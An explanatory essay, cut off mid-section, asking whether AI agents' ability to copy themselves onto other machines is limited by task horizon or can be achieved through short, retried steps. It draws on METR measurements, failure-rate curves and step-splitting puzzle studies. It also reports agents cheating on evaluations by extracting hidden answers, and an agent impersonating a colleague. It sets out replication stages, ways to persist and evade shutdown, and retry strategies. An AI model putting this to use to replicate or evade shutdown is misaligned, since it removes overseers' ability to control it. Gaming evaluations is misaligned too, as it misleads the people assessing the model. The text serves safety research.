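# Is AI self-replication limited by task horizon, or can it be done in short steps?

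## What AI self-replication involves and what a task horizon measures

An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read web pages, and write and execute code. Safety researchers care about this ability because a company cannot directly switch off copies on machines it does not control, as it can with a model on its own servers.

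People disagree about how close AI agents are to being able to replicate themselves. Replication requires an agent to finish many pieces of work in a row. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is a good guide to when agents will manage replication if it is one long task, but a much poorer guide if an agent can do it as a series of short tasks, with a few tries at each.

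### What a copy consists of

A working copy needs weights, a harness and instructions. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in large files. A model with six billion of these numbers, small by present standards, fills about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, take up hundreds of gigabytes and need several expensive processors working together. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model tools and memory and runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The instructions are a short text stating the goal. The harness and instructions are tiny, so the weights account for nearly all of a copy's size.

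An agent can also copy only the harness and instructions and have the new copy call a model that runs on a company's servers. This requires copying less, but the copy stops working if the company closes the account.

With the weights included, replication goes through these stages:

1. Get a machine. The agent rents one, receives access from a person, or breaks into one. The machine must be big enough for the weights.
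2. Move the files. For an open-weight model this can be an ordinary download. For a closed model the agent would first have to get the weights out of the developer's systems.
3. Start the copy. The agent installs the supporting software, loads the weights, connects the harness, and checks that the new model responds and can act.
4. Keep it running. Something must restart the copy after a crash, and the copy must pay for the machine or hold on to it some other way.
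5. Repeat. The copy does the same on a further machine.

Some test suites, such as the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, score the parts of replication separately. End-to-end success is a harder standard because the agent must complete every stage in one attempt, from the first instruction to a working copy.

Self-replication proper consists of getting a machine, moving the files and starting the copy. Persistence is keeping copies running over time. Adaptation is changing methods when the surroundings change or when someone blocks the old ones, and it can be needed at any stage. An agent that copies itself to a rented server and stops paying for it a month later has replicated without persisting. A population of copies can also persist for a while without adapting, if it relies on one method until defenders block it. People who disagree about whether an experiment showed "replication"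 may therefore really disagree about which of these abilities matters.

The standard definition from the early literature combines all of these abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself: make money, for example through freelance work or crime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Only the installing is self-replication in the narrow sense, so an agent that can only copy itself falls well short of the definition. Earning money and buying computing power belong to persistence, and switching strategies is adaptation.

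The threshold does not require the agent to escape from its developer, because it was meant to be useful even if a model's weights had already leaked. In that case, the hardest theft would have happened before the agent did anything.

The same team, at the organisation now called METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), tested four agents on twelve tasks chosen to be easier than the full cluster. Some of the tasks correspond closely to the stages above. One was to set up GPT-J, an open-weight model, on a rented cloud server. Another was to write a language-model agent, and a third was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. The agents ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude, and they completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and got many individual steps right, but failed to recover when something went wrong.

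Models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but one of the failures is still instructive. An agent had to carry out a simulated attack on the university account of a student who had agreed to take part. The run took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. The main agent delegated the background research to a helper that began with a fresh memory, and didn't tell it which university the student attended. The helper researched a different person with the same name, and the attack went ahead on the wrong facts. The mistake was a failure to pass on one fact between subtasks, and no particularly hard step caused it. The agent lacked coherent agency, which is the ability to pursue one goal over a long stretch while keeping track of plans, facts and earlier mistakes. But giving short assignments to fresh helpers is also what people have in mind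 when they say that replication does not need long stretches of work.

### How METR measures a task horizon

METR calls the task horizon a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

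First come the human times. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. (For 21 of the tasks it had no human timings and relied on researchers' estimates.) Then AI agents attempted every task about eight times each. Software scored the results, and METR turned each one into a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's record:

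p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

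Suppose the slope is such that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Then an agent whose 50% horizon is ten hours succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and, if the curve holds that far out, about 94% of the time on 24-minute tasks. It still succeeds 20% of the time on fifty-hour tasks. An agent therefore sometimes fails at tasks well within its horizon and sometimes completes tasks well beyond it, which matters a good deal for anything that takes many steps.

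The curve also averages over tasks that differ. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, includes a breakdown for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed third but not with tasks the agent always fails, so a single stage that the agent always fails would stop a replication attempt, however often the agent restarted it.

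A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on the hours a person would need to do them. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and an agent with a one-hour horizon could run for a month on a queue of small jobs.

### Where horizons stand now

When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November, they also found that public models had horizons of up to 27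 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If that pace held, the best public models would reach a task horizon of 40 hours (a working week) early in 2027 and 167 hours (a working month) around September of that year. Kwa and colleagues, extending the older trend, had expected models to reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Any limit that task horizon places on replication would therefore be temporary, and might end soon.

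Individual time-horizon estimates are rough. As agents improved, METR ran short of tasks hard enough to test them. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the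 horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The kind of work matters more than any of this. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Most of replication is command-line work, close to what METR's suite covers, but opening accounts with web services is not, and agents in 2023 often failed at it. Kwa and colleagues also found that, among tasks of the same length, agents do worse on "messier" ones, such as those where the environment changes while the agent works. The November update added more open-ended work, and the results there were weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. An agent can easily check whether a new copy responds to a prompt, but it may learn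 only when it is too late whether the copy is hidden well enough to be running next month.

Company data show that agents can succeed less often on ordinary work than their benchmark horizons predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A 27-hour horizon, with the slope assumed above, would predict about 87% on a three-hour task. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. When METR tried its method on fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and METR's benchmark times come from similar outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates are based on insiders' times, a task it lists as three hours would take such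 outsiders 15 to 54 hours. The same curve then predicts a success rate between 36% and 62%, which is consistent with the observed 46%.

Not everyone finds this sufficient. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that at 80% reliability agents manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated for current models on METR's scale are, by his estimate, 41 and 33 times longer, a larger gap than missing context alone would explain. It is hard to say which measure suits replication. An agent that has just arrived on an unfamiliar machine lacks context, much like METR's contractors, but its work becomes very messy if the machine's owner is trying to remove it.

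### The question

METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Replication could well resemble the maths problems while an agent is copying files, then become more like debugging once somebody starts deleting the copies.

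There are four competing arguments, and they don't all concern the same ability. The first is that replication is a single long task, so agents will manage it only when their task horizons reach days or weeks. METR has reasoned this way when judging whether particular models were dangerous. The second is that checkpoints (saved progress from which work can resume after a failure), retries and fresh copies let an agent with a short horizon complete the stages one at a time. The third is that a population of copies can grow even if most attempts fail, as long as each copy makes on average more than one new working copy before someone removes it. The fourth is that copying may be easy but surviving is not, because copies must act coherently over a long period to evade the people hunting them.

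## The case that replication is bounded by task horizon

The argument that task horizon limits replication has two premises: replicating and then staying in operation is a long job, and agents usually fail at jobs much longer than their horizon. METR relied on both premises in 2025 when it judged whether OpenAI's newest models were dangerous.

### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

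METR was looking for two abilities that it thought would have to come before an AI takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to run independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut them down. Rogue replication includes self-replication, persistence and a good deal of adaptation, so it involves much more than starting one copy.

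GPT-5 came first, in August 2025. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was very unlikely to produce either ability. By "incremental", METR meant an improvement no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks that supported this conclusion. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered questions about whether it knew of anything that would make the results misleading.

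In November 2025 METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and this time made the forecast numerical. The model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then checked whether this figure might be too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to about three and a half hours, counting runs where the model cheated as successes raised it to nearly four, and making both changes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR thought none of these figures was large enough to worry about.

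To project the horizon forward, METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous years. METR started the projections 60 days early in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model in-house for a while. For each future date it then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which is close to the worst case. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other reasonable ways of extrapolating gave answers below 20 hours, and it adopted 20 hours as its upper bound. Confidential information from OpenAI made it more confident in that number. The bound assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

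The last step was METR's judgement that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for rogue replication. It listed tasks that it expected to take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a language-model service that keeps working when hardware fails. The second task is close to what a population of copies would need to persist. METR had also tried the model, and an earlier version of it, on two real tasks of this length: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. All ten attempts failed.

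Those ten failures are weaker evidence than they look. On METR's curve, an agent with this horizon should succeed at a 20-hour task about 16% of the time, and at that rate ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six. The curve also implies that the 20-hour bound is not a hard limit, since an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still complete a 40-hour task on more than a third of its attempts. The horizon alone is therefore not enough to support METR's conclusion.

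METR's second ground, that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, closes the gap. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR also ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use the tools, at a time when horizons were already about an hour. When METR gave an agent a few tasks from the trial, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. METR therefore treated the benchmark horizon as a rough upper limit on what an agent could do in practice. It expected rogue replication to be harder than ordinary messy work, because fraud investigators and police would be looking for the copies.

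Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no information about real-world effects, relying partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. Software scores all the tasks, no other agents take part, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. An agent trying to keep itself running on rented servers would have little money, would deal with companies that can close its account, and might not be able to get another. If Witkin is right that the graph makes AI look too capable, METR's ceiling was too high.

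METR's report treats a 20-hour horizon as too short for rogue replication but doesn't say what horizon would be enough, and nobody else seems to have published a figure. METR could therefore clear a model whose successors would stay under 20 hours, but its method can't be used to assess a model with a 30-hour horizon.

### How errors compound over a long task

Why should agents fail at long tasks at all? Someone who can do eight hours of work can usually do sixteen. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an answer in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the whole. The chance of success is then qⁿ. If every step takes a person equally long, n grows in proportion to the length of the task, t, and success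 falls exponentially:

p = e^(−λt)

Here λ is a constant rate of failure per hour of human work. The 50% horizon H is the length at which p equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / H, and the formula becomes

p = 2^(−t/H)

The task horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

A replication project that would take a skilled person 40 hours is nearly 15 half-lives long for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so its chance of success is about 0.0035%. For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, which public models had reached by November 2026, the same project is about 1.5 half-lives long and the chance is 36%. The tenfold longer horizon makes success about ten thousand times more likely. If the project would take a working month of 167 hours, the 27-hour agent's chance falls to 1.4%.

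On this model, replication would go from practically impossible to quite likely in about a year, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in that time. Reliable replication would come later, since an agent would need a horizon of about 260 hours to succeed at the 40-hour project nine times in ten.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, using one adjustable number instead of two. He read the fit as a hint that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He also warned that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks.

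It did not hold up completely even there. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, which allows the failure rate to change as the task goes on. With H again as the 50% horizon, it can be written

p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the start is more likely to get through the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37, which suggests that a person who gets past the first few minutes seldom fails later. Bigger models failed less often, but their k was no lower. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

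On METR's own logistic curve, success at very long tasks declines more slowly still. The choice matters a great deal for some projects and hardly at all for others, as these calculated chances of success show. (The bottom row uses the slope that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 80% horizon was about 30 minutes.)

| Curve | 40-hour project, horizon 2 h 42 min | 40-hour project, horizon 27 h | 167-hour project, horizon 27 h |
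|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.0035% | 36% | 1.4% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 3% | 42% | 13% |
| METR's logistic curve | 10% | 42% | 18% |

Estimates of an agent's chance of success are similar when the project is only a little longer than the agent's horizon, but they differ by a factor of nearly three thousand when it is fifteen times longer. The claim that an agent with a three-hour horizon cannot do a week's work depends on assuming a constant failure rate, since on METR's curve such an agent would succeed one time in ten.

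The data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's for another seven. METR (2026) later tried eleven alternatives to its method, including the Weibull, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's usual curve did. None of the tasks in METR's collection takes more than 30 hours, so every entry in the table is an extrapolation.

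A figure like 10% is also hard to interpret. Ord pointed out, about the human data, that a group of people with different but constant failure rates will look like one person whose failure rate falls, because the weaker members drop out early. A mixture of tasks has the same effect. If an agent finds some kinds of work easy and others impossible, its record will also show a falling failure rate. "10% at 40 hours" could then mean that the agent almost always succeeds at one such project in ten and never at the other nine. In that case, a particular replication project would either almost always succeed or never succeed, rather than having a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, and someone would have to try it to find out which.

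All three curves also describe a single attempt from beginning to end. In Ord's derivation, the steps' success probabilities multiply because any failed step ends the attempt, so they no longer multiply when an agent can notice a failure and redo the step.

### After horizons passed 20 hours

METR's forecast did well for the period it covered, at least for OpenAI's public models. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of 11.3 hours under its standard scoring, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. But the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave a horizon of more than 270 hours, while excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these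 figures a robust measurement.

A 20-hour bound is of little use when the same model can fall above or below it depending on the scoring rule. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It gave no verdict on rogue replication, but wrote that for current models it saw capability as a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control than alignment. By November METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks, so the 2025 bound no longer holds on that measure either.

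METR does not appear to have published a new judgement on rogue replication, and its front page featured no replication assessment in early December 2026. The nearest thing is an investigation, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), of whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or made one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

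Defenders have more control over a rogue deployment inside a company than over copies on outside machines, but METR's reasons are still relevant to replication. It found that agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. In 2025, METR had said that agents could not yet do enough hours of work, and that messiness made things worse. By mid-2026, the number of hours was no longer the obstacle for checkable work. METR still doubted that agents could hold out against determined opponents, but mostly because of the kind of work this would require.

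Defenders of the horizon argument can reply that the relevant horizon is the one for messy work, which may still be short. Naam, whose estimates from company data are far below METR's, adds that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is typical, agents could pass 27 hours on METR's tasks while remaining well under 20 on anything resembling rogue replication. This reply preserves the argument but leaves it with nothing to extrapolate, because METR's suite does not measure the horizon for messy work. It also doesn't support the narrower claim that agents cannot copy themselves. Downloading an open-weight model to an available server and starting it there is a short, checkable job, and a 20-hour bound was never a reason to think agents would fail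 at it.

### Replication thresholds in company policies

AI companies once treated the ability to self-replicate as a reason to take action. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for stricter security if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. OpenAI's framework of the same year tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's control and gather resources. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that METR tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 86 tasks that METR considered prerequisites for dangers such as "self-proliferation", and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4.

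Both companies then moved their attention to AI that does AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Those hours marked the point at which Anthropic wanted better security and closer testing, and were not an estimate of what replication requires. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, outside the categories that trigger safeguards. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model with OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement.

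### Which model's horizon counts

METR's 2025 forecast was about the best models OpenAI might build. But a copy can only run a model that fits on the machine it has obtained, and that model may be much weaker.

How much task horizon limits replication depends on what gets copied. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to transfer its full weights to another machine and run there. The paper contrasts this with Google DeepMind's "LLM Worm" task, in which the agent writes a program that spreads across a network and consults a language model through an online service. Such a program can use a very strong model. A copy that carries its own weights can run without an internet connection, but it is limited to what those weights can do.

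Suppose that a leading model with a 27-hour horizon tries to replicate from inside a company. It cannot get its own weights out, so it installs a small open-weight model on whatever machine it can get. The leading model's horizon matters only for this first step, because the small model then has to keep itself running and make the next copy with its own abilities. If the small model is a year behind, and horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon is a tenth as long, or about 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the same horizon, so the table's first two columns also describe the leading model and the small one. The leading model completes a 40-hour project on roughly two attempts in five. The small model and its copies each succeed at a project of that size between one time in 29,000 and one time in ten.

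The one-year lag is only an illustration. METR has measured several open-weight models, but they include very large ones such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters and would not fit on an ordinary computer. A copy that got hold of a machine with several data-centre processors could run a model much closer to the best. But such machines are expensive, and their owners are more likely to notice someone else using them.

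The descendants also probably wouldn't face a 40-hour project. The founder has to work out how to do everything, whereas its copies might inherit a method that already works. But once that method stopped working, they would have to solve the problem themselves with a horizon of under three hours. Small models are improving too, so the lag only delays them. If it stayed at one year, models that fit on modest machines would reach the 27-hour mark around November 2027.

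## The case that replication can be done in short, retried steps

A replicating agent could retry a failed step without restarting the whole project, whereas the curves in the previous section assume it gets only one attempt. For example, once the weights are on a new machine, an agent that botches the installation can wipe it and start again without recopying the weights. If completed steps don't have to be repeated, a 40-hour project can be done as a series of short jobs, and the agent only needs a task horizon long enough for the hardest one.

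### What retries do to the odds

Suppose a project has n stages. The agent passes each stage with probability p on any one try, and it gets up to k tries at each. It fails a stage only if all k tries fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of completing every stage is therefore

P = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If replication takes ten stages and each try has a 70% chance of success, an agent with one try per stage completes the chain 2.8% of the time. With two tries per stage, it succeeds 39% of the time, with three 76%, and with five about 98%. Retrying adds little work because the agent repeats only the stages it fails. It makes about 14 tries on average, compared with about 115 if it had to return to the first stage after every failure.

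The same arithmetic applies to the 40-hour project from the previous section. An agent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had between a 0.0035% and a 10% chance of completing it in one attempt, depending on the curve. If the project is split into forty one-hour stages, the agent has between a 68% and a 77% chance of completing each stage on a single try, across the three curves. With up to five tries at each stage, its chance of finishing the whole project rises to between 88% and 98%.

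Splitting a task into stages without retrying failed ones doesn't raise the chance of success, and may lower it. If the failure rate is constant, forty one-hour stages with one try each have the same chance of success as one 40-hour task. If the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into a task (the k = 0.6 curve), splitting cuts the chance of success from 3% to about one in four million, because each fresh start returns the agent to the early period, when it fails most often.

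### Four conditions

The formula holds only under these conditions:

1. The agent or its harness can check whether a stage succeeded.
2. The agent can undo whatever a failed try did.
3. Tries are independent, so a failure on one try doesn't make failure on the next more likely.
4. Finished stages stay finished.

Even occasional checking errors can greatly lower the chance of success. If the check wrongly passes one failure in ten, the agent sometimes builds on a broken stage, and its chance of completing the ten-stage example falls from 98% to 65%. The agent can easily check copying by comparing the copied files with the originals, but it can't easily check whether it has stayed hidden.

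An action is harder to undo when it affects somebody else's system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have left the account renamed. A restored agent can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software labels each request so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates, but a language model writes the request afresh, and the label may no longer match. A replicating agent could therefore pay for the same server twice. A failed break-in is worse because it may alert the target's owner.

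Independence between retries is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. If each of the ten stages has a 10% chance of being entirely beyond the model, the chance that it can do all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, and retries cannot raise the chain's success rate above that. For long stages, 10% may be too low. GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and at that rate the maximum success rate for ten stages would be 1.7%.

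An average success rate can hide stages that a model fails every time. With five tries per stage, a model with a 70% chance at every stage has a 98% chance of completing them all. If it instead always passes seven kinds of stage in ten and never passes the other three, its chance is 2.8%. An agent can raise the limit if it has more than one method for a stage. A second method for every stage, with its own independent 10% chance of being out of reach, would raise the limit from 35% to 90%.

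Suppose the agent has a 5% chance on each try of losing its machine, and all its finished work with it. The ten stages take about 14 tries, so it would lose the project about half the time. This overall risk depends on what the owner and other defenders do, and improving the agent's success at each stage lowers it only by reducing the number of tries.

### A million steps without an error

Splitting a long task into short steps has worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone do well with up to five or six disks, but their performance drops sharply beyond that. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), a system that split up the task solved the twenty-disk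 puzzle without a wrong move.

The harness used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. The call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The harness repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

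Voting here did the job of a check. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the right answer at every one of s steps with probability

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

A model that errs once in a thousand steps has essentially no chance of making a million moves without an error. If it answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, its chance rises to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need little more computation per step.

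Voting is a poor substitute for a real check when the model is less reliable. In the ten-stage example, an agent that relied on voting alone would need a lead of seven votes and about 170 tries to match what 14 tries achieve with a dependable check. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, whereas an agent with a check can get through a stage where most of its tries fail. For risky work, though, voting has the advantage that the harness can take the vote before running a command, so there is nothing to undo.

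The result supports the claim that a copy could follow a recipe of almost any length, as long as every step is easy. It is also relevant to small models, because Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model small enough to run on fairly modest hardware, would have been the cheapest choice. In most other respects, the puzzle is unlike replication. A few numbers describe its entire state, nothing changes unless the system makes a move, and the moves are all much alike. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what would count as a step. They left open whether there are important problems that can't feasibly be broken into such small steps.

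### When the same error comes back

Fresh copies might do better than one long-running agent for a reason that the formula leaves out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list assigning a number to each of many common words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning, and most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

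The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Deleting the history helped, which supports handing each stage to a new copy that hasn't seen the earlier mistakes. But models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Agents now generally run on such models, so a fresh start probably helps them less than it would have helped the models of 2024.

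Keeping a running total resembles the bookkeeping in replication, such as remembering which files have arrived, but little else about it. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found that majority voting lengthened runs only marginally, which seems to contradict the Hanoi result. The difference is probably due to how many steps each vote covers. Meyerson's system votes on each move, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

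Voting at every step can fail when errors aren't independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step splitting on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. It too supplied the strategy. With voting at every step, GPT-5.2 solved the 224-move puzzle every time, the 255-move puzzle never, and the 288-move puzzle 96% of the time.

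Length can't explain that pattern, because GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time at a few positions in the 255-move puzzle. In this real example of the 35% ceiling, extra votes at those positions only confirm the wrong answer, and later calls can't detect the mistake because each call receives only the current position.

Pushkin and Abbé got past it by having the model work in larger pieces. When the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead, so that the problems with a bad move had a chance to show, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved all three puzzles every time. So a harness can split work into steps that are too small, and an agent may need enough context to see where a step leads. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models got stuck in largely different places, so a harness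 could also get past a sticking point by switching models.

Replication is probably more like Checkers Jumping than Hanoi, since renting a server and getting a large model to run on it are different jobs, and a model may be good at only one of them. Broader reviews support this view. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that agents that get most individual tool calls right often fail the overall task, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the point at which agents break down also varies by domain, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these puzzle results to replication.

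Evidence from agents doing more realistic tasks is worse for the retry argument. Wang and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to review 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required web research or code. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents often retried or replanned, but no response fully removed the error. When they replanned, they typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

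Restarting the agent from saved progress would often not have fixed the problem. According to the study, restoring it to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. Errors also tended to occur early, typically about a fifth of the way through a run, so a checkpoint saved at the halfway mark would usually have contained them.

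The study included only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and then succeed, and no human checked a sample of Claude's annotations. Its tasks also lacked the clear tests of success that some stages of replication have. A wrong answer about gyms can look just like a right one, whereas a model that fails to load produces an error message. The retry argument is strongest for stages where failure is that easy to detect.

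### What METR's checks show about retries and harnesses

METR ran two checks on its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result that are relevant here, though it didn't design either to test retries. In one, it calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task, to see how long a horizon its task suite could measure. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the composite's horizon to 15 hours 35 minutes.

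METR called these numbers "significantly biased upward". The composite's agents were chosen after the results were known, so lucky runs raise its score, and it may include some runs where the agent cheated. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close to that level with only one attempt per task.

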